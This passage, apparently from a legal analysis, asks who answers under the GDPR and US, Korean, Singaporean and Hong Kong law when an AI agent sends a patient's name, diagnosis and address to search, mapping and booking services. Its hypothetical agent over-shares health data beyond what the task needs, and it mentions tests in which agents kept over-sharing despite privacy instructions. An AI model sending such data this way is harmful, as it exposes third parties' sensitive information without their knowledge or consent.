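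The DPC disagreed. According to *WhatsApp decision considers scope of transparency obligations under the GDPR*, a summary by the law firm A&L Goodbody, the regulator found that WhatsApp was a controller because it alone decided the core aspects of the processing. WhatsApp had therefore failed in its duty to inform the non-users. The DPC fined it €225 million for this and for its failures to inform users. The regulator added that even if telling each non-user would take disproportionate effort, WhatsApp would still have to make the information public.

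This is the closest decision to Maria's private case. In both, a user gives a company access to a private store of other people's data, and the company can point out that it acted at the user's request. But WhatsApp had designed one operation that ran the same way for every user, while an agent does whatever task its user sets. The decision is therefore a good argument against a company's claim to be a processor for everything its agent does, but it is less helpful for a single call that the user has read and approved. If the agent had shown the daughter the referral note and the name of the plugin's operator, and she had pressed "send", the company would look much more like her email provider.

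Treating the company as a processor also creates a problem for Maria. The controller would be her daughter, who is exempt, so the company could refer Maria to someone who owes her nothing under the GDPR. The Court of Justice would probably resist this outcome, since it has often read "controller" broadly in order to protect people effectively.

### When nobody answers for the sending

Suppose the daughter installs an agent and its model on her own computer, and no company handles Maria's data until a tool call sends it to an outside service. The developer supplied the software but processed none of the data, and the daughter is exempt. Under the GDPR, then, nobody answers for sending the data, just as nobody does when she posts a letter. The search company, the mapping company and the plugin operator still answer for what they do with the data.

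This answer does not work for an agent that runs on a company's servers, because recital 18 makes clear that the GDPR still applies to the company. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a ten-point guide for users, recommends assistants that process data on the user's own device. That is sensible, since fewer companies then see Maria's file, but it can also leave her with no company to complain to about what the agent sent out.

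### What the daughter can consent to

The daughter can agree to the use of her own data. If the agent needs her calendar to find a free afternoon, her consent can give the company a legal basis for reading it and for sending her availability to a booking service. But consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed, so a single "yes" when she installs the agent probably doesn't cover a booking service that the agent finds later.

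The daughter cannot consent for Maria just because she holds the account. The GDPR defines consent as an expression of the data subject's own wishes, and the data subject is Maria. The daughter could pass on Maria's agreement if Maria had given it, or act for her with legal authority, but being related to Maria gives her neither. The AEPD similarly tells users that authorising an agent to read a mailbox does not entitle them to use the information it contains about relatives, colleagues or patients however they like.

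OpenAI's terms for apps and Anthropic's warnings about connectors don't fill the gap, because both address the user, not Maria. A prompt before each call would let the daughter remove her mother's name from the search, but her approval would not count as Maria's consent.

### People who do not know that an agent is reading

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises a number of global technology companies for the whole EU, addressed the situation of these other people on 4 December 2026. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) describes several weeks of talks with those companies. The statement warns that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives the agent access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of the most private data about a person. People who write to that person are likely not to know that an agent is in use. Maria could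 be one of them if she emailed her diagnosis to her daughter herself.

Several of the companies, unnamed in the statement, had planned to train their AI models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages, but have now committed not to. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion on both users and non-users, and says it does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies have also made commitments about special category data, and talks on that continue. The DPC reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, but Maria has no account with her daughter's agent, so she may have no setting to change.

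The commitments would not have stopped any of the three calls. The statement is expressly limited to training, and the DPC and its European counterparts are still assessing other data protection issues with agents. Training is also the easier case, because a company that improves its own model is plainly pursuing its own purpose. We therefore can't infer from the statement whether the same company is a controller when its agent sends Maria's diagnosis to a booking plugin.

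### The Spanish regulator's advice to users

The AEPD published its guide in October 2026, and much of its advice applies to Maria's daughter. Before delegating a task, users should ask what the agent can see, remember and do in their name, where it sends their data, and whether anyone else is affected. The guide suggests limiting access to one folder or calendar where the service allows it, and removing names from a document if the task does not need them. The daughter could have asked the agent for neurological physiotherapists in her mother's district and withheld access to the mailbox until she had picked one.

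The guide also recommends requiring confirmation before an agent sends or shares anything, and avoiding "always allow" unless it is really necessary. It advises users to check the recipient and read the attachment, because a summary can omit important details. It also advises telling the agent what it must not do, but the AEPD says such limits only guide the agent and do not replace permissions and confirmations. That fits the tests in which agents kept over-sharing after a privacy instruction.

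The AEPD warns users that they may be responsible for actions they have allowed an agent to carry out. It does not say that every private user is a controller, and the warning does not depend on that, since an agent can also buy things or accept a contract in its user's name. The guide is stricter about use at work. According to the summary in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026), employees should use only the assistants their organisation has authorised and never connect work email or documents to a personal AI account.

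Some of the advice no longer helps once the agent has made its calls. Users can't use the agent's own settings to delete information it has left with a booking site or a shop, so the AEPD tells them to ask each service to delete it. To do that for Maria, her daughter would first have to find out which services received the data, and the agent told her only about Thursday.

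## How do the United States and other countries answer the same question?

If Maria K. lived in the United States, the answer would depend on her state and on what kind of organisation ran the agent. Congress has passed privacy laws for some sectors, such as healthcare, but no general law like the GDPR. About twenty states have passed general privacy laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Private plaintiffs also sue under old statutes on wiretapping and hacking, with mixed results.

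US state privacy laws differ in which organisations they cover. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers for-profit businesses, so it normally wouldn't apply to a housing charity in San Francisco. Washington's My Health My Data Act doesn't exempt nonprofits, so it would apply to a charity in Seattle. It requires an organisation to get consent before sharing someone's health data, unless the sharing is necessary to provide something the person asked for. If both charities sent a search containing Maria's name and diagnosis, only the Seattle charity would have an obvious legal problem.

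Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The rule doesn't give Maria a claim, so she would need one under another law.

### California's categories

Suppose Maria rents from a large property company instead. The CCPA applies to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million, and to smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data. It doesn't use the terms "controller" and "processor". Under the CCPA, the same tool call can fall into any of four categories.

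| Category | When a tool call belongs in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to a service provider | The recipient works for the business under a written contract that bars it from selling the data or using it for other purposes | No right to opt out |
| Sale | A third party receives the data in return for money or "other valuable consideration" | Maria can opt out |
| Sharing | A third party receives the data for advertising based on people's activity across different companies' services, whether or not anyone pays | Maria can opt out |
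| Other disclosure to a third party | The business gets nothing in return, and the data is not for such advertising | No right to opt out of a sale, but the rules on notice and purpose still apply |

The agent's request would look the same in all four cases. If the mapping company's contract allows it to use Maria's address only to calculate distances, it is a service provider. If it may also use the address to improve its own products, it is probably a third party, and the property company must determine whether it received something of value for the data.

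California's attorney general has read "valuable consideration" broadly. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a claim that it had sold customers' data by letting other companies track them on its website in return for analytics and advertising services. Those companies had not paid Sephora money for the data. A property company that pays full price for a search service could fairly say that it received nothing in exchange for the data in Maria's query. That would be harder to argue if the service was free or cheap because the provider keeps the queries.

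A transfer is not a sale if the consumer directs the business to make it. If Maria had asked the agent to send her details to a particular practice, the referral would probably fall under this exception. It does not here, because the one-sentence request came from a caseworker and not from Maria.

The CCPA also requires a business to give notice when it collects data, stating what it collects, why, how long it keeps the data and whether it sells or shares it. The business has to disclose the categories of third parties that receive data, but not their names, so "booking services" might include a plugin the company doesn't know about. Oregon's law is closer to the European position because it gives people a right to a list of specific third parties.

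The purpose rule is harder to satisfy with general wording. A business may handle personal data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Under the regulations, this depends partly on what the consumer would reasonably expect, including whether it is apparent to her that other companies are involved. Maria would have little reason to expect a search company to learn her diagnosis from her landlord.

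The state has already enforced this rule over data much like Maria's query. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million, partly over allegations that it had sent advertisers the titles of articles people were reading. Some titles suggested that the reader had just received a particular diagnosis, though a title is weaker evidence of illness than a search that names a patient. The attorney general alleged that this went beyond the purposes readers had provided their data for, and that Healthline had assumed, without checking, that an advertising partner had accepted certain privacy terms.

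Still, unlike in Europe, a Californian business may generally sell an adult's data until she tells it to stop. Maria can't opt out in time if she doesn't know that an agent is about to send her data to an outside service.

### When the sender treats patients

American law is stricter when the sender is a healthcare provider. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, the clearing houses that process their claims, and providers that bill electronically. It doesn't cover a housing charity or a patient's daughter, even if they hold a record of the patient's diagnosis.

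Suppose an American physiotherapy practice runs an agent on its patient files. An outside company that receives, stores or transmits patient data on the practice's behalf is a "business associate". Before the agent sends the company anything about a patient, the practice needs a business associate agreement with it. The agreement limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to secure the data and report breaches. Business associates need similar agreements with their own subcontractors. The practice's agreement with its model provider therefore doesn't cover a search tool that a different company runs.

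The practice needs no such agreement to send a patient's details to another provider who will treat her, so its agent could email them to a neurologist. It would usually need one with the provider of a booking plugin. If a search company refuses to sign, the agent has to leave patient data out of its queries, unless the patient has given written authorisation or another exception applies. Deleting her name may not be enough, because HIPAA's standard method of de-identifying data requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including full postcodes and appointment dates.

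HIPAA also makes a provider liable for violations by staff and business associates who act as its agents in the legal sense. An AI agent isn't a person, so it can't be an agent in that sense. When a provider's own software sends patient data to an outside service, the provider itself has disclosed the data.

The law is less clear when the data doesn't include a name. In 2022 the US health department issued guidance warning hospitals about tracking code on their websites, including on pages that anyone could read without logging in. In June 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down part of that guidance, holding that an IP address combined with a visit to a public page about an illness did not amount to protected health information. A tool call containing a patient's name and diagnosis from her file is a much clearer case of protected health information.

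### Data sent by embedded code

Long before companies had AI agents, they embedded other companies' tracking code in their websites and apps. That code sent health data to outsiders without the companies deciding on each transmission.

GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, told users that it would not share their health information with advertisers. According to the FTC, code in its products sent Facebook, Google and others the names of medicines and conditions that users had looked up. GoodRx agreed in February 2023 to pay $1.5 million. This was the FTC's first case under its Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain companies not covered by HIPAA to report breaches. The FTC treated GoodRx's own unauthorised disclosures as the breach, and amended the rule in 2024 to include that interpretation.

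The following month, the online counselling company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for giving Facebook, Snapchat and others customers' email addresses and answers from a health questionnaire. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had put a recent graduate with no marketing experience and little privacy training in charge of most decisions about its use of Facebook's services. The agency faulted the company for delegating without supervision, rather than blaming the employee. That is also the most natural criticism of a company that gives an AI agent a tool directory and a patient file.

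The comparison has limits. Both companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory. They had made privacy promises and gained from the advertising, while Maria's agent was only trying to book an appointment. A deployer that promises to keep health data private is in a similar position to GoodRx. Without such a promise, the FTC would have to rely more on arguing that the disclosure was unfair. The FTC also has little power over genuine charities.

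The FTC's 2025 actions on AI products did not settle who discloses personal data when an AI agent picks the recipient. In August, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold automated sales agents, over advertising claims about how much its customers would earn. In September, it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, ordering seven companies to explain how they run them, including how they use and share what people type.

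### Contracts that no person has read

Since 1999, American contract law has had rules on software that acts alone. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no one knew about their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person.

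The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. A contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. The Act leaves the harder question of when an action is attributable to someone to other law. UETA's official commentary states more directly that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own.

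If the agent's contract is the charity's contract, then the agent's disclosure is probably the charity's disclosure too, but the electronic-agent statutes don't establish that. They exist so that people can rely on automated deals. If the charity's agent books a slot, the practice should be able to hold the charity to the booking. Maria is not a party to that deal, and the practice's reliance on it doesn't affect whether the charity was allowed to send her diagnosis.

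UETA sometimes lets a person cancel a transaction after making a mistake with an automated system that offered no chance to correct it, and the parties can return what they received. But if a company has read a patient's diagnosis, deleting its copy doesn't make the diagnosis secret again.

The two questions overlap when the agent accepts the plugin's terms of service. Section 14 may then help the operator argue that the deployer agreed to let the operator reuse the data. In California, those terms could make the operator a third party instead of a service provider, so the agent could change the legal category of its own disclosure by accepting them.

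Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The judges decided whether one side had known of the other's mistake by looking at what that side's programmer knew when writing the program. This worked because the program would always do the same thing in the same circumstances. The approach works much less well for an AI agent whose query nobody wrote in advance.

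### Wiretap claims

Many American privacy suits rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which prohibits reading a communication in transit without the consent of everyone taking part. It allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. It isn't limited to for-profit businesses, so a charity that the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) doesn't cover could still face a claim.

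A participant in a conversation cannot wiretap it, so most cases depend on whether a technology vendor is a participant's tool or an outsider. Some judges treat the vendor as an outsider only if it uses the data for itself, while others ask only whether it has the capability to do so. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies including Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's AI had listened in and transcribed the calls. A federal judge in San Francisco applied the capability test and refused to dismiss the case. Later that year, another judge let a claim proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI takes restaurant orders by phone. The customer alleged that the company used calls to improve its product. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

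Results at later stages have varied. In August 2025 a jury found Meta liable under the same act for collecting data from the period-tracking app Flo. Two months later, a judge called the act's language "a total mess" and ruled for an eating disorder clinic that had used Meta's tracking code, because the evidence did not show that Meta read the messages while they were in transit.

None of this fits Maria's three calls well. The charity's agent wrote a new message to the search company, which was the intended recipient, not an eavesdropper. An email that the daughter's agent finds in her mailbox has already arrived. A wiretap claim would be more plausible if Maria had chatted or spoken with the charity's agent herself and the model provider could use the conversation for its own purposes. Even then, her complaint would be that someone listened to her, not that the agent passed on her information.

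### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most direct American ruling on who is legally considered to be acting when an AI agent acts comes from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon told Perplexity to stay off its site, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

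The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, meaning a person. The panel found that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

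Comet's technical design mattered a good deal. The browser runs on the user's machine and fetches Amazon's pages from there. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Amazon replied that those servers made the decisions, and it relied on a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that caused messages to go out through its users' accounts. The panel noted that the earlier court had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers.

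If the same reasoning applied to personal data, Maria's daughter would have made the three disclosures and the agent company would have made none. But there are good reasons not to apply it. The panel was interpreting a criminal statute, so it resolved doubts against liability, and it worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users into criminals. Courts tend to resolve doubts about privacy laws in favor of the people whose data is at stake. The facts would also differ for an agent that runs on its maker's servers and sends queries from there. Smith left open whether different evidence might show that Perplexity exercised enough control, and whether it could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, such as tort.

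The case involved a disclosure of personal data, which the panel did not have to assess. The screenshots sent to Perplexity could include information from the user's private Amazon account. The Future of Privacy Forum had warned in 2025 that such screenshots can reveal intimate details of a person's life. Deciding whether the user or Perplexity "accessed" Amazon does not determine who answers for sending the screenshots.

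Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

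Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, with a notice that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". That argument also starts with the user, who accepted the conditions. The Ninth Circuit had expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act classifies a transfer of data by whose benefit it serves. The transfer is "provision to a third party" if the recipient uses the data for its own purposes, and "outsourcing" if the recipient uses it to do the sender's work. This resembles Europe's distinction between controllers and processors, but the distinction has greater consequences in South Korea.

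Provision usually needs the person's consent, and the sender must tell them who will receive the data, what it will be used for, which data will be shared and how long the recipient will keep it. Provision can rest on other grounds, but health data needs separate consent unless a statute allows the processing. Outsourcing needs no new consent, but the sender must have a written contract, supervise the contractor and publish its name. If the contractor breaks the law and causes damage, the act treats the contractor as the sender's employee when deciding compensation. PIPC's *개인정보 처리방침 작성지침* (2024), the regulator's guide to writing privacy policies, has separate chapters on provision, outsourcing and overseas transfers.

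South Korea's Supreme Court distinguished outsourcing data processing from providing data to a third party in a 2017 case about Homeplus, a supermarket chain that had sold data from prize-draw entries to insurers. Courts look at who needs the data and benefits from its use, whether anyone paid for it, and whether the sender actually supervises the recipient. A contract that says "outsourcing" is not decisive.

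In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the payment company Kakao Pay nearly 6 billion won (about $4 million) for sending data on about 40 million users to Alipay in China without their consent, although Kakao Pay had described the arrangement as outsourcing.

Both routes are hard to follow when an agent chooses services as it works. For provision, the charity would need to tell Maria the recipient's name before the agent has found one. For outsourcing, the charity would need a contract with the company first, as under Article 28 of the GDPR, and would have to publish the company's name. Some AI services already struggle with much simpler disclosures. Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* reports that the commission found policies that described recipients only as "partners" or "service providers".

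In an August 2026 call for reform proposals, the South Korean commission wrote that an agent might need new consent to connect to outside tools, that this exposes the limits of a system built on consent, and that agents require a new accountability structure (PIPC, 2026). In March, it had identified a risk that an agent's authority grows unintentionally as it links services, according to MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026).

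Companies are unsure about the same things. Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations that build or use agents. 최 (2026), in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야*, reports that eight of them named the status and responsibility of the parties as legally uncertain, the issue named most often. Seven were unsure how much of a user's authority they could hand to an agent. Most still had a person approve high-impact steps, including sending data outside. Fifteen organisations cannot represent a whole industry, but these adopted the safeguard before they knew who was legally responsible.

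The commission first planned standards for agents for June 2026, Digital Today reported, but they are now due in December. The commission's chair, Song Kyung-hee, said on 7 December that the guide would clarify how far the existing act applies (안, 2026, *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야*). Song said that an agent should access only the minimum personal data its instructions require, and that going further could amount to collecting data beyond what the person consented to. When an agent connects to outside tools, Song would ask whether the company responsible had taken the safety measures expected of a controller. This suggests the commission will start from existing duties while it works on new ones.

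### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act places most duties on the organisation that commissions the work. A "data intermediary", which processes data for another organisation under a written contract, has only a few duties, mainly to secure the data, delete it when no longer needed and report breaches. The organisation is responsible for what the intermediary does on its behalf as if it had processed the data itself. A charity in Singapore would therefore gain little by blaming the supplier of its AI agent. The act has no separate category for health data, although the regulator considers how sensitive the data is.

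In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit which tools and data an agent can reach, decide which actions need a person's approval, and agree on responsibilities with the other companies involved. It keeps people accountable for what agents do but creates no new legal roles, so the Personal Data Protection Act still determines who answers for Maria's data.

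Hong Kong places more of the responsibility on the organisation that hires a company to process data. Its privacy law doesn't directly regulate a company that only processes data for others, so the organisation that hired it must control it by contract or other means. The privacy commissioner's guidance on agents, PCPD (2026), includes a checklist under which organisations define an agent's purpose for collecting and processing personal data before they deploy it, and explain its use in their privacy notices.

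### Maria's three calls in three legal systems

For California, the table assumes a property company large enough to be covered by the CCPA, because the charity would not be. In all three columns, the search and mapping companies keep the data they receive and use it to improve their products.

| Call | GDPR | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search with name and diagnosis | The charity's disclosure, to a company that is a controller of the query it keeps | Disclosure to a third party; a sale if the company got something of value for the data | Provision to a third party, which needs Maria's separate consent |
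| Full address to the US mapping company | The charity's disclosure, again to a controller | The same as for the search | Provision to a third party, which usually needs consent; the rules on overseas transfers also apply |
| Referral note to the booking plugin | Most likely the charity's disclosure; the operator's role depends on its terms and conduct | Disclosure to a service provider only under a suitable contract; otherwise a sale or other disclosure to a third party | Outsourcing only if the charity has a contract, supervises the operator and publishes its name; otherwise provision, which needs Maria's separate consent |

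The sender would struggle to blame the agent in any of the three jurisdictions. The main difference is what the sender should have done first. In California, the property company might have complied by giving a general notice, signing a suitable contract or offering a working opt-out, as long as Maria would reasonably expect the use. In Korea, the charity would have needed either to make an arrangement with the plugin's operator before the agent found the plugin, or to have the agent pause while somebody told Maria the operator's name and asked for her consent.

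## Can an open-ended task satisfy the rule of purpose limitation?

The charity is responsible for all three calls, but that does not make them unlawful. Whether they are lawful depends largely on two rules in Article 5(1) of the GDPR. Under purpose limitation, in point (b), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way incompatible with them. Under data minimisation, in point (c), it may process only the data that those purposes require. An agent can choose its own steps and still comply with both rules, provided that somebody has defined the purpose of those steps.

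### How broad a purpose can be

An organisation has to state its purpose when it collects the data, but an agent works out what to do with the data much later. The charity might tell tenants that it uses their data "to assist them", but that would cover both physiotherapy and debt advice, and no call the agent made could fall outside it. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will set purposes too broadly "to encompass all potential operations". In a 2013 opinion, European regulators' joint working party gave "improving users' experience" and "marketing purposes" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague.

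A purpose can also be too narrow. If the charity says it will use Maria's data "to look up physiotherapists' telephone numbers", the agent goes beyond that purpose when it uses the data to fill in a booking form.

This dilemma is real but less severe than it looks, because a purpose is a reason for using data, not a list of operations. A caseworker who plans to phone a practice but uses its website instead has not changed her purpose. Likewise, an agent that unexpectedly checks whether a practice has step-free access is still finding Maria a physiotherapist. But if it signs her up for a drug trial because that might help her too, that is a new purpose. The charity could state its purposes as kinds of help, such as "arranging healthcare appointments that a tenant has asked for", and allow only tasks that fall under one of them.

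The remaining case is a step that serves the right purpose in a way Maria would not expect. The ICO warns that agents may take such steps, and may also seek out new information about people without their knowledge. It expects organisations to keep to what people can reasonably expect, so a step may be unacceptable even if it serves the right purpose.

Keeping personal data in the agent's memory also needs a purpose. The AEPD gives the example of a customer service agent that stores past complaints to answer future ones better. The organisation has to consider whether the agent needs the old customers' personal data for that, and whether it may use their data each time it deals with somebody else. The original booking does not justify the charity's agent remembering Maria's diagnosis and taking it into account when allocating flats next year.

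### When the charity collected the data for something else

Housing charities rarely record a diagnosis in order to book physiotherapy. If Maria disclosed hers so that the charity could find her a flat without stairs, using it for the booking is a new purpose. Unless she consents or a law provides for the new use, the charity has to assess whether the two purposes are compatible. Article 6(4) gives a non-exhaustive list of five factors for this assessment.

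| Factor | Maria's diagnosis, collected to find her a flat |
|---|---|
| Any link between the two purposes | Both help a disabled tenant to live independently, but housing and treatment are different services |
| The context of collection, especially her relationship with the charity | She told a caseworker who was helping her, and may expect the charity to use it when it helps her again |
| The nature of the data | Health data, which calls for more caution |
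| Possible consequences for her | Earlier treatment, but also strangers learning about her illness |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation | None in the agent's three calls |

The GDPR has no formula for weighing these factors. The Court of Justice applied them in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault. The Court required a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the later one, and found such a link between providing the service and fixing errors in the database behind it. But Digi was not allowed to keep the copy for longer than it needed for the repairs.

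If Maria had asked for help finding treatment, a discreet booking would probably be compatible with the reason she gave the charity her diagnosis. A search company's use of her query to improve its own product would not be, because that use has no real link to her flat and she would hardly expect it.

The AEPD adds a duty that agents make harder to meet. The charity must tell Maria about a new purpose before it uses her data for it, and must also tell her about any additional recipients the agent brings in.

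### Purpose, necessity and legal basis

A call can serve a proper purpose and still break the law, because three separate questions apply to it:

1. **Purpose:** does the call serve the purpose for which the charity holds the data, or a compatible one?
2. **Necessity:** does that purpose require each item in the call?
3. **Legal basis:** does the charity have a ground in Article 6 for giving this data to this recipient and, for special category data, an exception in Article 9 as well?

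People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered all three. The agent's aim of helping Maria is relevant to purpose, but it does not make her date of birth necessary. Her consent could supply a legal basis, but the charity would still have to leave out what the task did not need. A practice may well need a diagnosis that the charity has no right to send through an unknown go-between.

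The AEPD uses the example of a guest list to explain necessity. An organisation wants to know whether an employee is on the list for an event. It could download the list, which would mean processing everyone else's details, or it could ask the organiser about that employee. Zero-knowledge cryptography might answer the question without exposing anyone's details. The AEPD deliberately does not specify whether a person or an agent does the checking, because in both cases minimisation depends on how the processing is designed and what instructions are given.

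The same advice applies when the charity's agent opens Maria's whole file to find out which district she lives in. With outgoing data, though, a narrower request can reveal more. The narrower question protects the other guests' privacy, but it tells the organiser that somebody is asking about this employee. Maria's agent could ask a mapping company which practice is nearest to her home, or it could download the addresses of every practice in the city and calculate the distances on the charity's own computer. The download is bigger, but it contains nothing about Maria. An agent therefore has to minimise what it reveals as well as what it collects.

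The charity would probably rely on consent or legitimate interests as its legal basis. The AEPD describes a three-part test for legitimate interests: the organisation must clearly identify the interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's own interests and rights must not override it. A call that sends too much data will therefore usually fail this test as well as the earlier necessity requirement. Under recital 50 of the GDPR, a compatible new purpose does not need a separate legal basis. That may help the charity with the booking itself, but it does not lift the ban on processing health data.

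### Search queries that reveal an illness

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless one of its exceptions applies. The obvious exception for the charity is Maria's explicit consent. Another covers health and social care, but it requires a basis in law or a contract with a health professional, and someone under a duty of secrecy must be responsible for the data. The physiotherapy practice can normally use this exception. A housing charity might qualify if national law gives it a role in social care, but it would struggle to extend the exception to a search company.

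The ban also covers data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. In Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required people who ran publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published part of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing special category data, because readers could work out the person's sexual orientation from it. In 2024, it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even when they needed no prescription and the customer might have been buying for someone else.

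So deleting "multiple sclerosis" from Maria's search would not be enough, and removing her name would protect her far more. "Neurological physiotherapist for Maria K." names no illness, but the search company can infer from it that she probably has a neurological condition. Even "physiotherapist for Maria K." suggests that she needs treatment. The name of a medicine, a specialist clinic or a support group can do the same.

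The map request may have the same problem. An address on its own is ordinary personal data, but if the agent requests routes from it to six neurological practices, the destinations reveal what the trip is for.

Taken too far, this reasoning would bring most of what organisations know about people under Article 9, because a grocery order may hint at diabetes and a surname at a religion. The Court has not made clear how strong a hint must be for Article 9 to apply. Agents make this question more pressing because they are good at combining hints, as the tests with scattered clues showed. The ICO tells organisations to assess whether their agent could infer and use special category data, even when its purpose does not involve any. If it could, they must either have a legal basis and an exception and make people aware of the possibility, or restrict the agent technically.

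Recipients can also draw inferences. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, found that language models and agents do not create new data protection requirements. But it warns that advertising systems may combine what people type with their behaviour to infer information they never provided. A search company that also sells advertising is well placed to do that with Maria's query.

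### Applying the questions to Maria K.'s calls

| Call | Purpose | Necessity | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search with name and diagnosis | Covers the search, but not the company's own reuse of the query | Fails for both items | Fails without Maria's explicit consent |
| Full address to the mapping company | Covers the distance calculation | Fails, unless the route from her door matters | Legitimate interests could be enough, if the destinations do not reveal her illness |
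| Referral note to the booking plugin | Covers the booking; unclear for anything else the operator does | The name passes; the date of birth and diagnosis depend on what the practice needs, and on whether the plugin has to carry them | Needs an Article 9 exception, most likely explicit consent |

The agent stayed within the charity's purpose in all three calls, at least in its own use of the data. The search fails because it contained far too much data, and it would still fail if the caseworker had scripted every step. The task's open-endedness matters most for the referral note, because nobody could tell Maria about a recipient the agent had not yet found.

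Maria's consent would have solved much of this. Even a booking under only her name reveals that she needs physiotherapy, so the caseworker should have got her agreement anyway, and could have done so by phone. The ICO expects explicit consent to be difficult for agents unless people have a genuine choice. Maria would have one if the charity were willing to book by telephone. If the agent first finds a practice without using any personal data, the caseworker can then tell Maria who would receive her diagnosis and ask for her consent.

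### Must every task have its own purpose?

Some of the people the ICO consulted want an organisation or user to choose in advance which information and systems an agent may access for a specific purpose. Song Kyung-hee, the chair of South Korea's privacy regulator, takes a similar view. This would let anyone compare an agent's call with the stated task. But somebody has to state the task properly, and a one-line request may leave out a fact that decides what is necessary, such as whether Maria can walk to the bus stop.

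Others told the ICO that agents should have access to a wider range of information from the start, with controls, because context helps them perform better and personalise their results. An office assistant is also hired for more than one task, which lends this view some support, but the job is not itself a purpose for using data. An assistant who may open every tenant's file still needs a reason to open Maria's. The ICO accepts that too little access would limit what agents can do, but it rules out giving them information "just because it might be useful in the future".

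A general purpose is easier to defend when the agent handles only the user's own data, because the user, unlike Maria, chose the tool and sets each task.

One compromise, which some stakeholders suggested to the ICO, is to give an agent little access at first and more as it proves reliable. This is a sensible way to manage risk, but an agent's good record does not make it necessary to use a diagnosis in a search. The charity would still need to set a purpose for each task and enforce it with something stronger than an instruction in the prompt.

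Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen consider purpose limitation obsolete for agents and would change the law instead. Their argument is weak for an errand like Maria's, where the purpose was clear from the first sentence.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU is already reforming the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, though hardly in the way those critics have in mind. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position that the member states adopted in the Council in October, and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February. None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet.

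The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, would change purpose limitation mainly for research. Further processing for archiving, research or statistics would count as compatible with the original purpose regardless of the five factors in Article 6(4). This change would not help an agent booking appointments. The draft leaves those factors and the rule on data minimisation unchanged.

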